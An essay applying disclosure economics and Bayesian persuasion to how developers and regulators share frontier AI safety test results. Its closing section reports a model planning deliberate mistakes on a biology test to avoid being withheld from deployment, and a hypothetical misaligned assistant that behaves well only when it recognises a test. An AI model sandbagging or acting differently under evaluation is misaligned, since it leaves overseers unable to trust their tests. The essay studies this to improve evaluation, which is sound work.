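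Outsiders can check some disclosures more easily than others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of detail about a developer's internal tests. At the lowest level, the developer only states what it found. At the middle level, it adds its methods and sample sizes, and at the highest, it shares full reports and transcripts. Bare assertions are *cheap talk*, claims that take no effort to make and that nobody can check. Full transcripts come close to *verifiable evidence*, which a developer can withhold but not fake. Because transcripts can also contain hazardous information, the paper suggests redacting them or restricting who reads the riskiest reports.

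### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and their results put the probability of danger at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. The evidence is verifiable. The regulator knows that every developer has a result, but not what the result is. It delays each release by one week for every percentage point in its own estimate of the probability of danger.

If all five developers stay silent, the regulator assumes the average of 5% for each and delays them all by five weeks. The developer at 1% can cut its delay to one week by showing its result, and the developer at 3% can cut its delay to three. Once they do, the average among the silent developers is 7%, so the developer at 5% shows its result too. That leaves two silent developers with an average of 8%, so the one at 7% also gains by showing its result. Only the developer at 9% is left, and the regulator can infer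 its exact result from its silence.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) traces it to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and by Paul Milgrom. The regulator doesn't need the power to demand results, because each developer whose result is better than the average among those who stay silent has a reason to show it.

A regulator that only says yes or no will see fewer results. If it accepts a danger of at most 2% and blocks any model whose result it hasn't seen, the developer with a 1% result will disclose it. The other four will be blocked whether or not they disclose, so they have no reason to do so. The regulator still makes the right decision on all five models, but it learns less about the four it blocks.

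If the regulator consents even when it has been shown nothing, this pressure disappears, and a developer with a bad result has a strong reason to withhold it. Much current testing works this way, including the voluntary American and British pre-release tests.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

Unravelling also fails if the developer might not have a result. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent, because others can't tell whether it has a bad result or none at all. Mahmud and colleagues credit this point to Ronald Dye's 1985 work.

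Suppose 100 of 1,000 models like the one in the running example are dangerous, and developers have tested 80% of the 1,000 once. If they disclose clean results and hide flags, the models with no disclosed result are 200 untested ones, 20 of them dangerous, and 100 flagged ones, 64 of them dangerous. The probability that a model is dangerous when its developer discloses no result is therefore 84 in 300, or 28%.

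Hiding the flags does no harm here. The regulator was already blocking release at a 10% chance of danger. A developer that has seen a flag puts the chance at 64%, above its 20% limit, so it doesn't want to release the model either. A hidden result is a problem when it leaves the developer willing to release and the regulator unwilling, which here means a believed chance of danger between 2% and 20%.

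A third test can produce such a result. If two public tests come back clean and a private third test raises a flag, the belief rises from 0.5% to 7.3%, a level the developer accepts and the regulator does not. The developer will hide the flag if it expects the regulator to consent without seeing a third result.

Of 10,000 models, about 8,160 pass the first two tests, 40 of them dangerous. Suppose the developers privately run the third test on half of these. The regulator then hears nothing about the 4,080 untested models, of which 20 are dangerous, or about the roughly 220 that the third test flags, of which 16 are dangerous. When it hears nothing about a model, it therefore puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 36 in 4,300, or 0.8%, and consents.

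| Chance that the developer has a third result | Regulator's belief after silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | Release |
| 50% | 0.8% | Release |
| 80% | 1.7% | Release |
| 90% | 2.7% | Hold |
| 100% | 7.3% | Hold |

If the developer stays silent, the regulator consents to release unless it thinks the developer is at least 84% likely to have a result. The regulator may know that some developers are hiding flags and still consent, because most silent developers have no flag to hide.

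The regulator could do better by requiring the third test. If it counts a safe release as 1 and a dangerous one as −49, consenting after silence is worth about 6,160 to it over the 10,000 models. This rises to about 7,320 if every developer has to run the test and show the result. But if half of them cannot run it, perhaps because the specialist laboratory it needs is fully booked, the requirement blocks thousands of safe models and the value falls to about 3,660. The regulator should therefore block on silence when developers can readily get the result. It should announce this rule in advance, because once a developer has stayed silent and the risk is only 0.8%, the regulator will be tempted to consent.

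Without such a rule, the developer has little reason to run the third test, because it would release the model after either result and a flag might leak.

Some results don't exist because nobody knows how to produce them. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing a model without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant to require those safeguards only for models that also show long-range autonomy, which it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. A safeguard that depends on a capability nobody can measure may never take effect, and no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

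### Reporting only the good results

A developer that has run many tests can also choose which to report. Suppose the regulator will consent after two clean results, and a developer that wants release at any risk runs five independent tests and reports the best two. A dangerous model passes at least two of the five about 26% of the time, and a safe one almost always does. The regulator thinks the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.5%, but it is 2.8%, above the regulator's limit.

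The developer in the running example would not go this far, because two flags out of five would put its own belief at 21%, just above the level at which it stops wanting release. The regulator then relies on the developer's caution but can't check it, because the regulator sees neither the flags nor the number of tests.

Selective reporting is common enough that Dave and colleagues built it into a simulation of the market for AI evaluations. They model public reporting by letting a developer's published score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) rise but never fall. This is an assumption that would be hard to check, because unreported tests leave no public trace.

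*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, addresses this "file-drawer" problem. It includes questions about whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results, whether legal or strategic constraints limited publication, and about cryptographic commitments. Before testing, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan, which reveals nothing about the plan but lets others confirm later that the plan hasn't changed. If the regulator knows that the plan lists five tests and the developer reports only two, it can treat the three missing results as bad news. This restores unravelling, as long as the developer hasn't run tests outside the plan.

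Even a complete list of scores may not be enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that a low score may mean either that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that the testers failed to draw it out. A regulator needs to know how hard the testers tried before treating a low score as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

### What it costs to disclose

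Showing a result can harm the developer, because it may help a competitor or a lawyer may later use it against the company. In the running example, if the developer values a safe release at 1 and a dangerous one at −4, release after two clean results is worth about 0.98 to it. It will show those results to get consent unless the harm from showing them is nearly that large. Once consent is certain, the developer gains nothing by showing a third clean result, so even a small harm is enough reason to keep that result private. Regulators should therefore expect to see the results they insist on and few others.

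*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling. Participants asked what would protect a developer, evaluator or government body from legal or reputational damage if it disclosed a risk before anyone had a fix. Without such protection, the report concludes, these parties may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Participants suggested *safe harbours*, rules that shield those who report in good faith, and supported *tiered disclosure*, in which the public gets the broad findings and trusted technical bodies get the details.

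The workshop gathered opinions and did not measure how often anyone suppresses a result. Its explanation is plausible, but a safe harbour would solve only part of the problem. It would protect a developer from lawsuits for admitting a flag, which helps when the flag would not affect the release. It would not prevent the larger loss facing the developer at 7.3%, because the regulator will block a release that is still worth 0.63 to that developer.

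A penalty for hiding results could deter this developer if the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeded 0.63 times the value of a safe release. If the regulator discovers one hidden flag in ten, the penalty must be more than six times that value. A fine capped at 3% of turnover, like the one the European Commission can impose, would be too small for any model worth more than about 5% of turnover, even if discovery were certain. A recall would hurt the developer more, since it also takes away the benefit of the release.

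Participants also wanted a trusted third party, outside government and industry, to help companies share information. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they said was created because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Such a channel may bring in more reports, but a report withheld from the regulator cannot affect the release it concerns. The channel would mostly help with later decisions, by showing regulators what to test for.

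### When a veto makes sharing unnecessary

Under a unanimity rule, a party with bad news can block deployment without sharing that news, while a party with good news has to convince whoever is blocking.

The table shows both cases in the running example. In the first four rows, the model has passed two public tests and someone privately sees a third test raise a flag. In the last three rows, the model has passed one public test, so the regulator is blocking at 2.3%, and someone privately sees it pass a second.

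| Private result | Who has it | What that party does on its own | Would sharing change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag (belief 7.3%) | Developer | Still wants release | Yes, the regulator would block |
| Flag | Evaluator with a veto | Blocks | No |
| Flag | Evaluator without a veto | Cannot block | Yes, the regulator would block |
| Flag | Regulator | Blocks | No |
| Clean result (belief 0.5%) | Developer | Wants release but cannot get it | Yes, the regulator would consent |
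| Clean result | Evaluator | Favours release but cannot get it | Yes, the regulator would consent |
| Clean result | Regulator | Consents | No |

Disclosure rules help most when the developer holds a flag, because the developer doesn't want to share it and nobody else can act on it. The developer will share a clean result without being required to. An evaluator without a veto has a motive to share its flag, but the developer may have the right to review what the evaluator publishes, so the evaluator needs a way to reach the regulator without going through the developer. This is a reason to give evaluators either a veto or direct access to someone who has one.

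For a model already in use, the positions are reversed if withdrawal needs everyone's consent. Any party with good news can refuse to withdraw the model, so a party with bad news has to persuade the rest. Suppose the regulator privately sees two flags on a deployed model that had passed two public tests. Its belief rises to 56%, well above the developer's limit, but the model keeps running until the developer sees the flags and believes them.

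Secrecy hinders an agency more after a model's release than before it. The cyber tests under the American executive order are classified, so an agency with informal power over a release could use a classified flag to hold the model back without explaining why. After release, it would struggle to persuade the developer to withdraw the model based on a result it cannot show. An unexplained veto also causes a problem before release, because the developer's engineers won't know what to fix.

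### Claims nobody can check

When a developer says its private tests went well but offers no proof, the regulator has to ask whether a developer with bad results would say the same. Mahmud and colleagues note that in the classic theory, cheap talk can become uninformative as the parties' objectives diverge. A developer that says its own model is too dangerous to release is easier to believe, because it gives up revenue by saying so.

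The regulator can learn something even from a bare request for release. If it knows that the developer has run two tests and accepts at most a 20% risk, it can infer that both came back clean, because one flag would have raised the developer's risk estimate to 27%. But if the limit is really 40%, the developer would also ask for release after one flag, so the request should lower the regulator's estimate only to 3.9%. A developer that had run no tests would also ask, because it would accept the initial 10% risk. The regulator would therefore need to confirm that the tests took place and know how much risk the developer accepts.

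A regulator can sometimes get truthful reports even from a party that cares only about the outcome. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) illustrates how with a policy maker and a biased adviser. Either a mild or an aggressive new policy is right, with equal probability, and only the adviser knows which. The policy maker gains 1 from the right policy, loses 3 from the wrong one and gets 0 from keeping the status quo. The adviser gets 0 from the status quo, 1 from the mild policy and 2 from the aggressive one, regardless of which policy is right. If the policy maker always accepted the advice, the adviser would always recommend the aggressive policy, and the policy maker would lose 1 on average.

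Suppose the policy maker instead commits to approving every mild proposal and vetoing half of the aggressive ones, chosen at random. Either proposal is then worth 1 to the adviser on average, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If it tells the truth, the policy maker gets an average of 0.75, compared with 0 under the status quo. Hu and Lei prove that, in their more general model, no other arrangement that keeps the adviser truthful does better than a veto arrangement of this kind. In the best one, the policy maker vetoes only when the reported case is extreme enough, and does so more often as the case becomes more extreme.

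For AI releases, the mild policy could be limited access for vetted users, and the aggressive policy could be a general release. The regulator would approve every request for limited access and reject a fixed share of requests for general release, including some it believes are justified. It has to commit to this beforehand, because if it approved every request that looked justified, every developer would ask for a general release.

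The result is sensitive to how much the adviser values the aggressive policy. If the adviser values it at 3 instead of 2, it always recommends that policy, and the policy maker loses 0.5 on average. If the adviser values it at slightly less than 2, it always recommends the mild policy, and the policy maker loses 1. To rely on this result, a regulator would have to know very precisely how much a developer gains from each kind of release.

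The method also needs a middle option between release and no release. Without one, a developer that cares only about release will give whichever report is most likely to get the model released. To keep the developer truthful, the regulator would have to make release equally likely after every report, and the reports would then be useless. A regulator may also be unable to defend a random veto in court. Under the optional limits in Anthropic's June framework, for instance, an agency could act only on listed violations. Checking a random sample of developers' claims and punishing false ones looks more practical.

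### What developers have published

Developers' promises to publish still let them withhold a lot. In 2023, the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the first round of commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. A company would not break its commitment by publishing nothing about a model slightly less powerful than its rivals' best.

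At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test for and limit severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated review by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counts twelve companies that have published such policies. By the summer of 2026, with American and European compliance deadlines approaching, five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that these had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The timing is at least consistent with the theory, since companies had more to lose by staying silent as the deadlines approached.

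In a safety framework, a company makes promises about future results, with exceptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's commitments on the transparency of its results a score of 64%. The company promises to publish relevant evaluations and each model's risk classification, while limiting hazardous information and protecting commercially sensitive material. These exceptions are sensible, but they also give the company an innocent explanation for any result it leaves out.

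Developers often leave out the results of their safety reviews. When Google released Gemini Flash 2.0, its announcement described a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee. *EvalCards* (2025) found that the announcement gave no concrete safety findings and did not name the benchmarks behind the review. A company could make the same statement after a careless review, so outsiders cannot tell from it how thorough the review was.

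Disclosure seems weaker still for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index in which researchers identified 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it, for only four. The developers of the other nine may have had bad results, good results they saw no need to publish, or no results at all. Surveys like this count only what is public, so they cannot measure the chance that a silent developer has a result, the most important number in Dye's model.

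### What governments have shared

The American government gained access to more models in 2026 and published less about them. In May, its testing centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By the following month, the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026).

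By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. The Associated Press confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

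If the centre has been instructed to stay silent, outsiders can infer nothing about any particular model from its silence. Its results could still matter within the government, because the White House may see them and has informal power over releases. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of new models, although company executives said the voluntary process promised in the executive order did not yet exist (University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). A developer that has received such a request may reasonably expect trouble if it shows the government nothing.

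But developers and outsiders have had trouble finding out what the government wants to see. In August, the administration met technology leaders to finalise a review that would apply only to "closed" models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) said it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Companies that take part in the review may know more than the public.

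On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Business Standard).

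A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain American organisations could use it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute's director acknowledged this but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The request was for a delay rather than a ban, so the Astra test would be consistent with the policy if American authorities had seen that model first.

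The White House's request gave developers a political reason not to disclose. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* (enikos.gr), citing Politico, reports that the companies had to choose between withholding their models from the institute and risking the White House's displeasure. Even a developer confident of a clean result had a reason to withhold its model, so the institute's lack of a result on Mythos 5.1 is not a bad sign about the model. A developer that expected the institute to flag its model could give the same reason for withholding it.

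Britain cannot block a release, but the missing test could have provided evidence to parties that can, such as the developer's own board, and to the European Commission, which can order a model off the EU market. If American authorities test a model first and publish nothing, other governments must rely on what the developer chooses to show them until they can test the model themselves.

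## Judging a test chosen by the party that wants release

A developer can influence a release decision without withholding anything, because it often chooses the test. Suppose it announces the test in advance, everyone knows how often the test passes safe models and how often it passes dangerous ones, and the developer publishes the result whatever it is. The regulator can trust the report completely and still gain nothing from the test.

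### A test that is just good enough

In the running example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the regulator accepts a risk of at most 2%. Suppose the developer wants to release a model however dangerous it is. It designs a test that passes all 900 safe models and 18.4% of the dangerous ones. About 918 models pass, 18 of them dangerous, so a model that passes has a 2% chance of being dangerous. That is within the regulator's limit, so it consents, and 91.8% of models are released.

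The regulator counts a safe release as 1 and a dangerous one as −49. The 900 safe releases add 900 and the 18.4 dangerous ones subtract about 900, so the regulator would have done about as well by blocking everything.

| Test | Releases per 1,000 models | Dangerous releases | Value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer's design | 918 | 18 | 0 |
| Fully revealing | 900 | 0 | 900 |

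Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 theory by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The regulator in this theory knows how the test works and updates its belief correctly. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) notes that the best test for the party that wants release leaves the regulator exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting when it approves, and certain that rejection is right when it rejects.

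Both features arise because the developer wants as many releases as possible. Flagging a safe model would lose a release for no benefit, so the test flags only dangerous ones. Flagging a dangerous model also loses a release, but it makes a pass more reassuring, so the developer chooses a test that flags just enough of them to satisfy the regulator. If the test passed 19% of dangerous models instead of 18.4%, the risk after a pass would be slightly above 2% and the regulator would approve no releases.

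The developer in the running example is more careful than this one. It counts a dangerous release as −4, so the designed test is worth about 827 to it per 1,000 models and the fully revealing test is worth 900. If both tests were free, it would choose the fully revealing one. But the difference is only about 7% of the value of a safe release for each model tested, and the extra cost of a much more expensive test could easily exceed that. A reviewer should therefore ask how much the developer would lose if a released model turned out to be dangerous, and check its choice of test more closely when that loss is small.

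The design also depends on knowing the regulator's limit. Suppose the developer thinks a limit of 1% is as likely as one of 2%. A test aimed at 2% has a 50% chance of getting 918 of every 1,000 models released, while a test aimed at 1% is certain to get 909 released. The developer chooses the 1% test, and a regulator whose limit is 2% gains about 455 per 1,000 models. Unclear limits can lead a developer to choose a more demanding test.

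### When the tester can misreport

So far, the developer has had to publish its test result. Li and Xu remove that requirement in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*. In their model, a project needs the consent of a tester and a second party, and the tester may not know how demanding the second party is. The tester publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private and can say anything about it. It then proposes the project or drops it, and the second party accepts or rejects any proposal. The tester can also lose from a bad project, so it sometimes wants to veto the project itself.

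Li and Xu prove that when nobody can check the tester's reports, the tester can do no better than a test with two results, one that leads it to propose the project and one that leads it to drop it. If two different results both led to a proposal, the tester would always report the more persuasive one. The second party would know this and ignore the difference.

Learning less can even help the parties agree. Suppose a thorough test would sort models into five equally common grades, with risks of 0%, 1%, 3%, 12% and 34%, which average 10%. A developer with a limit of 20% would want to release models in the first four grades, and it would report all of them as 0%. The regulator could infer only that the model belonged to one of those four grades. Their average risk is 4%, which is above the regulator's limit, so it would refuse them all, including the models with no risk.

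Suppose the developer commits to a cruder test, which shows only whether the risk is at most 3%. Models that pass have an average risk of 1.3%, so the regulator consents. Models that fail have an average risk of 23%, which is above the developer's own limit, so the developer has no reason to lie about a failure. Three fifths of models are released, compared with none under the thorough test.

The cruder test is a *threshold test*, which passes every model on the safe side of some line. Li and Xu show that this form is best for the tester when both parties prefer safer projects and disagree only about how safe a project must be. The tester gives up some projects it would have liked, such as the models at 12%, to make its proposals acceptable.

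The parties may also rank models in opposite orders. If they are unsure how capable a model is, greater capability may please the developer and worry the regulator. If the second party dislikes uncertainty more than the tester does, the tester's best test is one that leads to proposals only for models in a middle band. If the second party dislikes uncertainty less, the best test leads to proposals for models at the two extremes. In both cases the second party may be impossible to persuade.

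The regulator would still be better off with evidence it could check. If it could see each model's true grade in records that nobody can fake, it would accept the models at 0% and 1% and refuse those at 3%. Each tested model would then be worth 0.3 to the regulator on average, compared with 0.2 under the pass-or-fail test. A reviewer who receives only a pass should ask for the records behind it.

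The cruder test also stops working if a failed model isn't risky enough to deter the developer from releasing it. If the riskiest grade carried a 24% risk instead of 34%, a failed model would have an average risk of 18%. The developer would still want to release it and would report a pass, so the regulator would ignore the report. No other pass-or-fail test would work with these grades either. But if new liability rules made the developer count a dangerous release as 5 times as bad as a safe one is good, instead of 4, the highest risk it would accept would fall to 16.7%. It would then report failures honestly, and the safer models could be released. Li and Xu prove more generally that a tester can benefit when some outcomes become worse for it. A developer might therefore have a selfish reason to support more liability.

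The weak point of this argument is the AI developer's promise to learn less. The developer sees many results during training, and if it already knows the grade, the regulator again faces an average risk of 4%. An outside laboratory could run the test and return only a pass or a fail, but the developer's engineers would then have little idea what to fix.

### Choosing the request along with the test

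A developer may also choose how wide a release to request. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a proposer who chooses both a policy and a test. Policies lie on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. For an AI model, 0 could mean no release, 1 unrestricted release, and the points between increasingly wide access.

The veto holder's ideal point depends on facts that neither side knows yet, and it may be negative, meaning that the veto holder would want tighter rules than the current ones. The veto holder's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and this ideal point. The veto holder accepts any proposal up to twice its expected ideal point, because such a proposal is at least as close to that expected point as the status quo is.

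Suppose the regulator's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.25. Without a test, the developer can propose 0.5 and be sure of getting it. It can do better with a test that reveals only whether the ideal is below −1/3. One time in nine, the regulator learns that its ideal is below −1/3, and the developer gets nothing. Otherwise the regulator's expected ideal rises to 1/3, and the regulator accepts a proposal of 2/3. If the developer's loss also grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, its average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

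Kim and colleagues prove that the developer always does best with either a threshold test or no test. A test is worthwhile for the developer only if the worst news would make the regulator want no release. Otherwise, the developer does best to reveal nothing, since evidence would make the outcome less predictable without widening access on average. A missing test may therefore be deliberate, most likely when the regulator is already inclined to allow some release.

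These results require the proposer to dislike uncertainty about the policy, and they change if the veto holder's loss grows in proportion to the policy's distance from the one it prefers. They also require the proposer to commit to the test and report the result truthfully. A proposer that wants the same policy whatever the facts are cannot persuade anyone with cheap talk.

### Several veto holders

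If every veto holder worries about the same danger and sees the same evidence, the developer only has to persuade the strictest. Li and Xu show that their results carry over to several parties in this way. In the running example, the evaluator, whose limit is 5%, benefits from the regulator's strictness. The test designed to bring the risk down to 2% is worth nothing to the regulator but about 551 per 1,000 models to the evaluator.

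Extra veto holders can matter more when the developer doesn't know their limits. If each limit is equally likely to be 2% or 5%, the chance that at least one is 2% rises from 50% with one veto holder to 87.5% with three, so the developer has more reason to choose a test that satisfies the lower limit.

Veto holders may also worry about different dangers, such as hacking for one agency and pathogens for another. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) compares two ways of persuading such a group. In *general persuasion*, the evidence shown to each party can depend on all the dangers, as with a single safety score. In *individual persuasion*, each party sees evidence about its own danger only. Under a unanimity rule, it makes no difference whether the parties see their evidence publicly or privately.

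With general persuasion, the sender leaves the strictest parties indifferent, as the developer did with the regulator, and the more lenient ones gain. With individual persuasion, the outcome depends on how closely the dangers are related. If they are unrelated, the others learn nothing from one party's approval, and each party gets a test that is just good enough to persuade it. If they always occur together, the sender persuades the strictest party, and the others approve without any evidence of their own.

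Between these extremes, the sender may do best by telling the strictest parties everything about the danger each of them faces. This is more than they need to be persuaded, but their approval then reassures the others, who may accept a weaker test or simply follow their lead. Bardhi and Guo call the fully informed parties "information guards".

The party that wants release does at least as well under general persuasion as under individual persuasion, and the reverse is true for the strictest party. A strict cybersecurity agency should therefore ask for a test of hacking skills alone and be wary of an overall safety score. The other agencies may reasonably disagree, because some of them can do better under general persuasion.

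The voting rule also affects the quality of the test. If any two of the three parties could approve a release, a developer that always votes yes would need only the evaluator's vote. The developer's test could then pass 47% of dangerous models, so 47 of every 1,000 models would be dangerous and released, compared with 18 under unanimity. Bardhi and Guo find that under any rule short of unanimity, a sender that can give each voter a separate recommendation based on all of the dangers can get every project approved.

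The parties in these models cannot investigate for themselves. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar 2025), a lobbyist chooses a free public test, and committee members can then spend resources on their own investigations. All members want to enact good policies and block bad ones, but they differ in how sure they need to be. Akkar proves that the committee does best to let its most demanding member decide alone. No other voting rule gets more information from the lobbyist, enacts more of the good policies, blocks more of the bad ones or uses fewer of the members' resources on investigations.

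The decider benefits from being able to investigate even if it never does. Suppose the regulator could run a perfect test of its own at a cost of 0.49 of a safe release. If the developer's test left the risk at 2%, or anywhere above 1%, the regulator would rather run its own test than consent. A developer that wants the most releases will therefore design its test so that a pass leaves a risk of 1%, and the regulator will consent without testing. The regulator gains the equivalent of about 455 safe releases per 1,000 models and spends nothing on testing. This is a good argument for giving regulators laboratories, even if they seem to go unused.

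The member that demands the most evidence may not be the one with the lowest tolerance for risk. An evaluator with a limit of 5% would test at any risk above 0.5% if running the same perfect test meant giving up 0.095 of the value of a safe release. It would insist on more evidence than the regulator, and Akkar's result would favour letting it decide. That result assumes all members agree on what counts as a good policy, so it does not cover a party that would block a model it knew to be safe, perhaps to help a rival company.

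### Who decides when testing stops

A developer can usually look at one result before deciding whether to run another test. Henry and Ottaviani study this process with a company that pays for research and an evaluator that doesn't. The company wants approval whether or not its product is good. All results are public, and the evidence gradually points towards a good or a bad product. The company can always give up, but the power to demand more evidence varies across the three arrangements they compare, each of which resembles a period of American drug regulation.

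In the early twentieth century, drug companies decided what evidence to present about a drug, and doctors decided whether to use it. In the model of this arrangement, the company can ask for approval only once, and it stops testing as soon as the evidence is good enough. As research costs and impatience shrink towards zero, the outcome approaches the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. A developer can therefore get the benefits of a carefully designed test just by choosing when to stop testing.

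After about 106 people died from a medicine containing a toxic solvent, a 1938 law set up a formal approval process. The Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. An evaluator with this power demands more evidence than it needs to approve a product, because the company pays for the evidence. The company expects this and gives up sooner on doubtful products, including some good ones.

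After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, amendments in 1962 let the agency set standards before research began. An evaluator that can commit in this way chooses a standard stricter than its own limit but more lenient than the one it would otherwise demand. Both sides do at least as well as without the commitment, and the company becomes willing to continue with more of the doubtful products.

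The running example shows how this leniency can help. Suppose one test has flagged a model, so its risk is 64%, and each further test costs the developer 15% of what release is worth to it. Three clean results in a row would lower the risk to 1.6%. The developer has a 31% chance of getting them and, because it would stop at the first flag, expects to spend 27% of the value of release, so it carries on testing. If it needed four clean results, its chance of success would fall to 29% and its expected spending would rise to 32%, so it would give up.

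Without a commitment, the regulator would ask for a fourth clean result after seeing three, and a developer that close to approval would run the extra test. A developer that foresees this demand would not start testing at all. If the regulator instead promises to consent after three clean results, it gains on average about 0.06 times the value of a safe release, from a model the developer would otherwise have abandoned.

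If testing were free and immediate, the regulator should promise to consent only when certain that a model is safe. The developer would then have to supply a fully revealing test, and the regulator would gain 900 per 1,000 models instead of nothing. The promise would have to be binding, because a regulator that faced a 1% risk would be tempted to consent.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does best under the first arrangement, in which the company decides when to stop. They measure what is best for society by adding the company's gains to the evaluator's, and a strict evaluator ignores the cost of research and the company's benefit from approval. I hesitate to apply this result to AI. The sum measures the effect on society only if the regulator's losses include the harm to everyone else, and a few more weeks of testing would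 probably do little harm compared with a wave of ransomware attacks. The model also assumes that approval can't be withdrawn later.

### Where AI evaluation departs from the theory

In all these models, the parties know what a test result means. The regulator can accept a pass that leaves a risk of exactly 2% because it knows that the test passes 18.4% of dangerous models. Nobody knows this figure for a real test of a frontier model, and a test designed to be just good enough leaves no room for error. If the test actually passed 25% of dangerous models, the risk after a pass would be 2.7%.

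The example also assumes that the parties start from the same belief. Suppose instead that the developer thinks 10% of such models are dangerous and designs its test accordingly, while the regulator thinks 20% are. After a pass, the regulator would put the chance of danger at 4.4%, which is above its limit, so it would refuse release. This disagreement protects the regulator from a test tailored to its limit, but it can also lead an honest developer to misjudge how much evidence it needs.

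The developer is supposed to commit to a test before it knows how the model will do. In practice, it has watched the model throughout training and may know which tests the model will pass. The regulator then has to treat the choice of test as evidence too, because a developer that skips an obvious test may have a bad reason for doing so.

Finally, the theory assumes that the thing being tested behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A drug works the same way in a trial as in ordinary use, but an AI model may process a test differently from ordinary work if it can tell them apart. This can happen whether or not the model has desires. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests which ignore this possibility are likely to become uninformative. It compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal,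 in which software detected an emissions test and switched the car to a cleaner mode.

Their paper includes an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model was taking a biology test and had been given documents saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it recognised the test and planned some deliberate mistakes. It then reasoned that this might be a test of ethical behaviour, changed its plan and submitted correct answers.

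Kovařík and colleagues also show how a reassuring calculation can fail. Suppose a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, whether or not anyone is testing it. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the assistant is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognises every test and writes secure code only during tests, it passes all 1,000 and the chance stays at 50%.

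In the running example, two clean results bring the risk down to 0.5% if every dangerous model has the usual chance of being caught. If only 13% of dangerous models recognise both tests and pass them, the risk is about 2%. If half do, it is 6%, and a third test of the same kind would barely change it.

The paper's evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and its examples of deception by AI models come from simulated settings. Models at the time scored modestly on benchmarks of how well they understood their own situation, though the paper predicted they would improve. This evidence supports treating it as a serious possibility that a model will recognize a test, but it doesn't give a reviewer a figure for a particular model.

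### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer should find out who chose the test and what they knew when they chose it. If the developer chose it after months of internal testing, a pass deserves less weight than a pass on a test the regulator chose. One remedy is to draw the tests at random from a large pool after the developer has finished the model. The developer can still prepare the model for the whole pool, but cannot pick the tests that suit the model.

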